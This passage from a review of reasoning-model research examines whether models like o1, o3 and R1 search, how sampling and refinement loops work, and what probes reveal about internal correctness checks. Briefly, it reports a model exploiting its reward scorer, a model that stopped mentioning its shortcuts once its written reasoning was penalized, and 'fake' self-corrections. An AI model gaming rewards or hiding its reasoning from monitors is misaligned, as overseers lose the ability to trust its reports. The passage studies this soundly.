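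Process rewards are the most likely to make this distinction unclear. A process reward model doesn't need an answer key, so it could keep guiding the reasoning model after training. If it gives its judgements in words, they could also become part of the chain of thought. One of o1's published chains contains an option followed by "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." That could be a proposer and a verifier alternating in the same text.

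### The case for one long chain

Lambert changed his mind a few weeks before the o3 announcement. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024), he argued that o1 writes one long chain of thought, and that any search happened during training. He kept two of Rush and Ritter's candidates, "guess and check" and "learning to correct". He still expected OpenAI to use language models to find mistakes in failed chains and write better continuations, but only to produce training data.

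Lambert also had a new explanation for the chart. OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each problem, sorted them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. The chart would then relate accuracy to computation even though no one had set how much computation the model used. Each group would need enough answers to every problem, since otherwise the long answers would mostly belong to the hard ones. Lambert had some experience to draw on. When his team ran RLVR on its open model Tulu 3 for much longer than was useful, the model started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

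People at OpenAI backed this account. On the day of the o3 announcement, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese posted that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning further. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the post. Lambert said in replies to readers on Interconnects that many OpenAI employees had given him "a nod of approval" when he withdrew his first theory.

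VentureBeat also quotes Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who called the combination of search and reinforcement learning a "dead end". Zhou admired reasoning models because they produce their thoughts token by token, without searching over possible continuations. Unlike McAleese, who worked at OpenAI and could speak about its models, Zhou worked for a competitor, so his statement is an opinion about how to build reasoning models, not evidence of how o3 worked.

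The lecture slides *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2025) illustrate the point with a puzzle much like Countdown, which asks for 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. Gemini 2.0 factored 2025 into 45 × 45 early on and worked toward products close to 45, which removes most of the search. Its answer was (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

The total is right, but the expression leaves out the 6, even though the model wrote that it had used every number exactly once. Changing the second bracket to 3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1 would have solved the puzzle. The example supports Zhou's claim that a good idea can replace a lot of search, but a simple checking program outside the model would have helped.

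### Six samples or 1,024

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published enough figures about the o3 test to check part of Chollet's description. At OpenAI's direction, it ran o3 with two sample sizes and got these results on the 100 puzzles that were not public.

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
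| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

*OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) argues against Chollet that the larger setting used about 57 million tokens per puzzle because it drew 1,024 samples of ordinary length for a reasoning model, not because it ran a longer or more heavily branched search within each sample. Lambert first estimated about 78,000 tokens per sample from the price alone, before he noticed that ARC Prize had published the token counts.

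These totals don't rule out a small tree search of fixed size inside every sample, because 56,000 tokens could be one chain or several short branches added together. Some of the other figures are puzzling. On the 400 public puzzles, the same calculation gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the small setting and 23,000 in the large one. If all six samples ran side by side for 1.3 minutes, each produced over 700 tokens per second, more than ten times the rate in the large setting. ARC Prize may have averaged the time over puzzles that ran simultaneously, but it doesn't explain how it measured the time.

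The system also needed a way to reduce the 1,024 samples to a final answer, since the benchmark allows only two attempts per test grid. Lambert inferred that it used a majority vote, partly because OpenAI's charts for o1 had included votes over 64 samples. ARC Prize doesn't say which method was used. If a separate model scored the samples, then Chollet was right about the evaluator and the test used best-of-N, whereas a majority vote would have involved no verifier. In both cases, the published evidence shows repeated sampling and no sign of tree search.

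OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting.

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also describes sampling the model repeatedly and checking within each sample. According to the paper, o1 improves its programs "over the course of a single sample", much as o3 does by cross-checking them. The paper doesn't mention tree search. This omission is weak evidence because OpenAI keeps trade secrets, but a hidden search procedure would have contradicted the paper's main argument that o3 no longer needed search procedures designed by people.

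### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model that outsiders can run themselves, using only the usual software that generates one token after another. It solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 79.2% for o1. A model can therefore reach o1's accuracy without a separate search program. This removes the main reason to suppose that o1 used one, though it doesn't prove that o1 didn't.

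DeepSeek had tried two of Rush and Ritter's other candidates first. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three problems with process rewards:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people are too expensive to collect on a large scale.
- The model learns to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation.

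Monte Carlo tree search did no better. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the search depends at every step on a value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, explains that this value model was hard to train, so R1 could not keep improving through search.

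DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show that either method is unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since used a modified tree search to find solutions during RLVR training, but not when the finished model answers.

R1 also weakens Lambert's original argument from the chart, because the amount of computation it uses varies without a setting to control it. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking a vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although those answers used more tokens in total than the average R1 answer. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples can't build on one another, whereas later parts of a chain of thought can correct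 earlier ones.

But sampling several answers from a reasoning model still helps. A majority vote raised R1's AIME score to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the problems. So a company with a good reasoning model has a reason to sell a more expensive version that makes several attempts.

### Parallel attempts in products

Several companies appear to have done this. Lambert cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, takes the most common answer from several parallel attempts. He considered this likely, but OpenAI had not published the method.

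More recent systems reason over several attempts instead of only counting their answers. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "heavy thinking" mode for an open model, which first makes several attempts in parallel and then reasons over the results in a second stage. The second stage could combine a correct start from one attempt with a correction from another to reach an answer that no single attempt found, which a vote cannot do. In the developers' tests, heavy thinking consistently did better than majority voting, and its advantage grew with the compute budget.

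The LongCat report says that several leading models have introduced similar modes, and cites OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. *HeavySkill* (2026) lists Google's Gemini, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and StepFun's PaCoRe as examples. A product with such a mode does, as a whole, search if the second stage judges the attempts and decides what to keep, even if the same model produces and judges them.

Token counts alone can't show whether a model runs a separate search program. On one ARC-AGI puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Those 138,000 tokens could come from one very long chain of reasoning or many shorter ones.

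### Refinement loops

Those two counts come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, who identify the "refinement loop" as the main theme of that year's progress. They define it as a process that repeatedly turns a program or model into a slightly better one, guided by feedback. The term covers several different things:

- An evolutionary system, similar to AlphaEvolve, improves programs until they reproduce all of a puzzle's example grids.
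- Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve.
- A verifier model gives feedback on a chain of thought, which the system then improves.

Chollet and colleagues also see signs of refinement in the chains of thought of commercial models. They quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing that it needs to "re-examine" part of a puzzle, and they interpret longer chains as allowing more rounds of exploration and verification. This is a looser claim than Chollet's in 2024, because a single chain of thought can now count as a refinement loop with no evaluator outside it. The term "refinement loop" can therefore refer to a program around the model, a change to its weights or the text it writes, so the term alone doesn't identify where the search happens.

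The clearest commercial example is the software Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It raised the model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, from 31% to 54%, and increased the cost per puzzle about 38 times, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq published the code, so anyone can see that the software is a search program separate from Gemini.

### Open models and closed services

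Anyone who downloads R1 can confirm that it answers with one chain of thought and no outside verifier. The same is true of other open models run in the ordinary way. LongCat's developers have described what their heavier mode adds. A company that hosts an open model could still add voting or a verifier without telling customers.

The public evidence on closed models consists of employes' statements and a few test results. It suggests that the standard versions of o1 and o3 generate one long chain of reasoning, and that the highest scores used repeated sampling. OpenAI has not published enough to establish how many attempts its more expensive modes make, how they combine them, or whether a separate verifier helps to choose. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build general-purpose versions of programs like Poetiq's into their own services. Customers would still send a question and receive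 an answer, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the added program.

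## Does written reasoning work as a search with checks?

R1 answers with one long chain of thought and no separate search program, and the standard versions of o1 and o3 appear to do the same. Any searching these models do must therefore happen in that text or in the activations. For the text to work as a search with checks, it has to meet three conditions:

- It contains more than one candidate, complete or partial.
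- Its checks accept right candidates more often than wrong ones.
- A failed check changes the outcome, because the model drops or repairs the candidate.

Here is an invented chain of thought for the earlier Countdown puzzle, which asks for 65 from 7, 19, 36 and 55.

| Text | Candidate | Check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "55 + 19 − 7 = 67, and 36 can't turn that into 65." | New, partial | Rightly fails | The model drops it |
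| "7 × (36 − 19) − 55 = 64. Close, but no." | New | Rightly fails | The model tries something else |
| "55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65. That works." | New | Rightly passes | The model keeps it |
| "Wait, let me check. 91, 84, 65. Yes." | Same as before | Rightly passes | None |

The first three lines are a small search. The fourth only confirms the answer, though it would have been useful if the sum had been wrong.

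Small changes would break the search. If the second line ended with "64. That works", the check would not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model rejected 64 but gave that expression as its answer anyway, the check would have no effect.

A reader can judge the first two conditions from the text. Testing the third requires an experiment, because the model might have moved on to 55 + 36 even without writing "no".

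### Teaching a model to write out a search

*Stream of Search (SoS)* provides the clearest evidence that text can work as a search. It trained two small models from scratch on the same Countdown problems, one with only direct solutions and the other with search transcripts, 43% of which never reached the target. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51%, compared with 26% for the other. The search-trained model made about two arithmetic errors per transcript and didn't closely follow any one of the search strategies in its training data.

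The transcripts included the current numbers, the comparisons with the target and the backtracking, but not estimates of how promising each branch looked. The model had to make those estimates without writing them down, so even here the text contained only part of the search.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained small Llama models to write a special marker when they should backtrack, which improved their Countdown results. Much of the gain remained even when the software didn't let the models backtrack, which suggests that the marker was useful as a judgement of the current attempt.

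*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports the opposite result on a harder type of puzzle. Each puzzle gives a few equations in which symbols stand for digits. The operations are also hidden, and the numbers may be written backwards. No single equation reveals a digit, so a solver has to guess, test the guess against every equation and backtrack. Patel's search program solved 71% of the puzzles. Patel then wrote out searches as text in eleven formats and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them, but its accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%.

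The model had learned to write text that looked like a search with checks, but it hadn't learned to base its verdicts on the arithmetic in those checks. At least 97% of the arithmetic was right, yet the verdicts often contradicted it. In one case the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. In the most common type of check, the arithmetic was always right, but the verdict was right only 35% of the time.

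To confirm that search was the obstacle, Patel trained the model on the same puzzles with the symbol key included. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. With only half the key, accuracy was 5%, because the model still had to search for the other half.

The paper's title is too broad, because the Countdown model did learn to search in writing. Countdown with four numbers has 1,152 paths, whereas Patel's puzzles have up to about 50 billion combinations of digits and rules, and the model had to answer within 7,680 tokens. The source of the transcripts also matters. On another task, finding a rule that transforms eight-bit strings, Patel's own transcripts gave about 5% accuracy. Training on the model's own successful attempts raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

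The winner of the competition that supplied these puzzles got around the problem with a model that memorised 4,205 equation patterns, each with a list of possible solutions. When answering, the model recalled the list for one equation and tested the entries against the other equations. This is still a search, though a much smaller one, because the model uses checks to choose between several candidates. Patel instead calls it memorisation and verification, not search.

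### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

Most reasoning models don't learn from the transcripts of search programs. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how written checking develops during reinforcement learning in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown in the same way. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama.

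To test whether these habits mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then reached Qwen's level. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. With meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. The benefit therefore came from the pattern of trying and checking rather than from extra text or correct answers.

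This is good evidence that written checks help a model learn, but it doesn't show that any particular check in a trained model's reasoning affects the answer.

Counting written checks can also be misleading. Late in training, Qwen was still trying and rejecting candidates, but it stopped writing verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just listed attempts until one worked.

### Making a model continue

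One way to test whether more reasoning helps is to make a model continue when it tries to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of reasoning. Whenever the model tried to end its chain of thought, their software could remove the end marker and add the word "Wait".

In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. On the AIME 2024 competition, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers out of 30 to 17. The gains levelled off after about six additions of "Wait", and adding it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

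"Wait" contains no information about whether the answer is wrong, so the correction has to come from the model. But the software controls when the model looks again, which is an important part of checking. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million chains of thought and found that models rarely changed approach on their own, and that doing so seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a change when the model was very uncertain reliably improved accuracy. Models may therefore be able to benefit from a second look without being good at recognising when they need one.

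### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often models correct themselves without such help. They collected 3,427 chains of thought on five sets of math problems from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that gave an answer to the problem, and the researchers compared each answer with the next.

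More than 90% of the reasoning between successive answers left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% of it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how much checking helps, because most first answers were already right. If a model gets 85 of 100 problems right at first and later corrects two, it has corrected 2% of all its answers but 13% of the wrong ones. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. The net gain from further reasoning was therefore about a sixth of the problems the model would otherwise have failed. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the software stopping the model too early.

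The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the reverse of what an efficient search would do.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further and argue that a model's first solution is usually its best. They examined Qwen3-32B's attempts at AIME 2025, excluding those where every solution was correct. Later solutions corrected a wrong first one in 7% of the remaining cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 13%. This suggests that continuing past the first solution does more harm than good, but Kang and colleagues found a small net benefit in all eight of their models. Kang and colleagues tracked individual answers, while *FoE* compared whole solutions, which may explain part of the conflict.

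Checking after the first answer may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on chains of thought cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning exposes a model to more ways of solving each problem.

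Adding more examples of successful corrections didn't make the models better at correcting themselves, but Chen, Wang and colleagues' smaller models became better at judging when rewarded directly for correct verdicts.

### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method depends on identifying the first answer. People who reviewed 426 of the marked answers agreed with 94% of them, so the marking seems reliable. But the method doesn't count checks made before that answer. In the invented Countdown example, it might find answers only in the last two lines and record a single confirmation, missing both rejected attempts.

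Other experiments suggest that models correct themselves more often at this earlier stage. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. While working on its first solution, the model made a real correction 67% of the time and a "fake" one 32% of the time, changing the wording but continuing with the same mistake. In later solutions, it made fake corrections 64% of the time and refused to change anything 31% of the time, which leaves about 5% for real corrections.

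*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 43% of cases on grade-school problems and 82% on competition problems. This is some of the best evidence that a written check can change the outcome, because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves.

Small models can also find mistakes when asked. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model looked for the first wrong step in short calculations that each contained one error. It often chose the right step, and most of its other choices were only slightly after it. But the calculations were simple, and the request to find an error implied that there was one.

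### The same question on 2026 models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The closest test on recent models is *AhaPro* (2026). Guo, Qin and colleagues gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words or phrases through pictures and the arrangement of characters, and compared the first answer in each model's visible reasoning with its final answer. The table shows results for five of the models.

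| Model | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Net gain in accuracy | Visible reasoning per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.8% | 5.9% | 8.4 points | 1,311 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.9% | 0% | 11.4 points | 105 characters |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 5.3% | 2.8 points | 19,205 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 4.7 points | 310 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.6 points | 1,492 characters |

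All eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, which is further evidence against the claim that the first solution is best. However, even Qwen 3.8 Max corrected fewer than a quarter of its wrong first answers.

Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of chains of thought that identified a conflict between the answer and the clues contained no useful revision afterwards. Models also abandoned better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro abandoned 653 of the 1,084 it found.

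The results for GPT and Claude are hard to interpret because the visible text, at a hundred characters or about one sentence, is probably a summary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw chain of thought (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, *Position*), so these models may have made and rejected many candidates that Guo and colleagues couldn't see. The figures for models with longer visible reasoning are more informative, but rebus puzzles also test image recognition and wordplay, so the rates may not apply to math or programming.

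### Why a failed check may not help

Guo and colleagues also tested what stops a model from recovering. They took cases where two Qwen models had a wrong answer and had detected a conflict. They restarted each model from that point with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict.

When its earlier reasoning was included, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer 57% of the time. Removing the reasoning lowered this to 25%, but raised the share of right answers only from 10% to 18%. For Qwen 3.8 Max, removing it lowered the rate of keeping the wrong answer from 48% to 9% and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Earlier reasoning therefore made the models less likely to drop a wrong answer, but when they did drop one, they usually gave another wrong answer. Removing the reasoning also caused more mistakes when the original answer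 had been right.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models that could see their own failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. When they wrote about why it had failed, their next attempt differed more, but they did no better than when they started again without seeing the failure. The smallest model did 6.1 points worse.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) reports repeated failures in an open-ended task. Eight models had to write trick questions that were not already in use, each with an obvious wrong answer and a single right one. The researchers told the models which questions had failed and asked them to explain why before trying again.

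The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 81% of the classified failures were followed by another failure of the same kind. Explaining the mistake did little to prevent this repetition. Among second attempts that failed, 84% repeated the original type of failure when the model had written an explanation, compared with 89% when it had only tried again. Reasoning models had no advantage.

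This task doesn't directly test a chain of thought, because each explanation came from a separate call after the model had finished answering. The grading was also uncertain, because three language models judged every question and their combined verdicts agreed only moderately with people's, though two human graders initially agreed no better. The result is still relevant to written checking because it suggests that a model can describe a rule correctly and then break it again.

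### Does the text report the computation?

Even a chain of thought that affects the answer may be a poor account of how the model reached it. The text can omit a step that the network carried out, or include one that had no effect on the answer.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism* found that versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right final answer to 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems while leaving the inserted mistake in their reasoning. They corrected it in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. They may have noticed the mistake without writing so, or solved the problem again while writing the final answer. Either way, someone who read only the chain of thought would have expected a wrong answer. A more worrying omission occurred when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which made the model stop mentioning many of its shortcuts.

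Other steps seem to have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes cases where a model writes out checks, then gives a wrong answer without using them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on grade-school math and on classifying short texts as positive or negative. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. Steps mattered more in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning. But these tasks are easy enough that current models may not need any written steps to solve them.

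Difficulty seems to make a difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy factual questions, the probes could identify the answer long before another model could tell it from the text, which continued as if the answer were undecided when it was effectively settled. On hard science questions, the text followed the models' changing answers more closely.

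Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where the probes also found a large change in the model's preferred answer. This is evidence that not all such phrases are imitation. But a correlation across responses doesn't establish that the written backtrack caused the change.

### The case against calling it thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that writing it improves a model's answers, but deny that users can rely on its apparent meaning.

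Their main evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. The training data included transcripts from A*, a standard search algorithm, so software could check whether each step of a model's transcript was valid. Valid transcripts were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the transcript for a different maze. These models did as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped transcripts.

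A transcript swapped in from another maze can't be a search for a path through the maze being solved, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the model a consistent format to fit. Transcript length was also a poor guide to difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long search when given an open space with no walls.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and warns against relying on written reasoning for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

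The maze results show that text can look like a search and improve accuracy without being one, but this may not happen in large reasoning models, which learned from ordinary language and write in a much freer format. Gandhi and colleagues also found that wrong solutions could be good training examples, but in their experiment meaningless filler didn't help. The recoveries from inserted mistakes are even harder to explain if the content of the text has no effect.

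Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that an "aha" can't mark a sudden realisation, because the only change between steps is one extra token. But the network processes the whole text again with that token included, and Boppana and colleagues' probes suggest that its preferred answer can change as tokens accumulate.

Kambhampati and colleagues' argument is strongest as advice to users. In a study they cite, people who couldn't check the answers themselves accepted more wrong ones when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. They recommend verifying the answer itself. Their criticism excludes calls to outside tools, so it doesn't apply to o3's brute-force tests.

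## Do models hold an internal judgement of correctness?

A model can reach the right answer while leaving a mistake uncorrected in its chain of thought, as some versions of DeepSeek-R1 often did. Some of the checking may therefore happen in the activations rather than the text, and researchers look for it there with probes and causal interventions.

### How a probe works

For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, often several thousand. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

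**probability that the answer is right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).**

The x's are the activations and the w's are the weights. For example, if there are two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

To train the probe, researchers record the model's activations for many answers already marked right or wrong. Software then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's probabilities fit the marks. The researchers test the probe on answers they kept out of training, often using AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Always predicting the more common result can raise accuracy but not AUC.

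Even when a probe scores well, the model may not use the information it detects. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with correctness. For example, if a model usually gets easy problems right, a probe that recognises easy problems will seem to recognise right answers.

Causal interventions are a stronger test. Researchers can turn off part of the network by setting its output to zero, or "steer" the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its activations. If the model's verdict changes as predicted, the verdict depends on what they changed. Almost any large change can disrupt a network, so they also need a control, such as turning off the same number of randomly chosen parts.

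### Reading intermediate answers

A chain of thought often mentions several answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another model extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the answer key. A probe then read the activations at the last token of each piece.

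For an 8-billion-parameter version of R1, the probes had an AUC of 0.82 on grade-school math, 0.84 on competition math and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter version, the AUC was above 0.9 on AIME problems. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, with roughly 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being correct turning out to be right.

The probes were less reliable on kinds of problems they hadn't been trained on. One trained on grade-school math scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to guessing, although one trained on logic puzzles did fairly well on math. The smaller model's probes that were trained on other problems and tested on AIME gave probabilities that were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average.

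Zhang and colleagues also found a signal before the model had finished writing an answer. On competition math, a probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the best probe. The early signal may also reflect how easy the problem is, and a prediction made before there is an answer can't be a check of that answer.

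A probe trained on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse. The researchers suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal.

### Stopping early

The researchers then used the probe to decide when the model should stop reasoning. Their software checked the intermediate answers in order and accepted the first one that the probe rated above a threshold. On about 500 competition problems, the full chains of thought gave 88.6% accuracy. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe gave 87.4% with roughly the same number of tokens.

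Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information. The experiment supports the first part of this claim, at least for math. It also shows that the model kept writing after reaching answers that an outside observer could have accepted with confidence.

But the extra writing could have other explanations. This model was trained to imitate chains of thought from the full-sized R1, so it may recheck its answers only because R1 did so in those chains. It may also use the signal for something other than stopping, such as choosing which of its answers to give at the end. Testing these explanations would require changing the signal and measuring what the model does next, which the researchers didn't try.

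### Inside a Countdown solver

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make such changes, in a model that only had to solve Countdown. For *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using the R1-Zero recipe. One of their example puzzles is the earlier one with the target 65.

Reinforcement learning made the model's text very uniform. The model listed one attempt after another and marked each with "(this works)" or, if the target was 28, "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew where each verdict would appear and could study the activations just before it.

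1. They trained a linear probe in every layer to predict whether the next word would be "this" or "not". After the first few layers, its accuracy was usually above 90%. Adding the probe's directions to the activations could reverse the verdict, though the paper supports this with selected examples only.
2. They looked for weights that push the activations in the same directions. Each layer contains a block that adds fixed vectors to the activations in varying amounts. The researchers compared the relevant vectors with the model's vocabulary and found that some were closest to words such as "success" and "correctly", and others to words for "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese. The exact opposite of one "correctly" vector was closest to "wrong" and "incorrect". Setting the success vectors to zero made "this" less likely, but it was still the model's first choice.
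3. They turned to attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. With all 33 turned off, the model almost never accepted a correct solution.
4. They ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each one's weights should activate the success vectors, then turned off the highest-ranked heads one by one. Three heads, all in the same layer, were enough.

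The test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. With the three heads off, the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept writing. Most of the success vectors also became inactive, which links the heads to the weights found in step 2. The control was to turn off random sets of three heads instead.

This is good evidence that an internal check affects what the model does next. But the check is very simple, since the model only has to compare a number it has just written with a number in the prompt. Turning off the heads that look up the target would also stop the model from checking even if another part of the network made the comparison.

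The check doesn't seem to cover the arithmetic either. In the paper's example output, the model writes that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10, when it is 6, and rejects the attempt only because −10 isn't 28.

Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Other settings of their method picked out different small sets of heads that also disabled the check when turned off.

### What carried over to other models

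The researchers repeated the experiment on the Qwen model from before reinforcement learning, with five solved examples in the prompt. Turning off the heads that attended to the target again disrupted the check almost every time, but turning off only the three most important heads was less effective. Lee and colleagues suggest that the base model already had a way to check and that reinforcement learning concentrated it in a few heads.

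The result was weaker in a general reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1. The smallest reported set of heads for this model contains 351 of its 1,920 heads, or 18%. Even with all 351 turned off, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first and then recovered, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Either the remaining heads were enough for a second check, or the model had other ways to compare the numbers. In both cases, the finding about the three heads applies to how one specialised model checks its answers, and is not a reason to expect a similar switch in every reasoning model.

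All the puzzles also state the target, so a model can compare its answer with the prompt. To check a historical fact or a step in a proof, it would have to use what it learned in training, and Lee and colleagues can only speculate about whether it would use similar parts of the network.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

A model's judgement of correctness is useful only if the model acts on it, for example by backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that backtracking also builds on representations that exist before reasoning training.

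The researchers collected 300 chains of thought from the 8-billion-parameter version of R1, and GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked. They then ran the same text through the Llama base model that this version was made from. They recorded the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted its average activations. The difference is a direction that they could add to either model's activations.

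Adding a direction taken from the base model to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction didn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so its effect wasn't just to promote that word. It worked about as well as a direction taken from the reasoning model, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training therefore seems to have connected an existing pattern to a new behaviour.

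It is less clear what the pattern represents. It might be doubt about the current answer, but it was also present in much ordinary reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, but measuring it doesn't predict that behaviour well. Zhang and colleagues' probes predict correctness, but nobody has shown that the model uses the information they detect.

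The researchers tested only one reasoning model. They also measured backtracking by counting words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes.

### Judging code without running it

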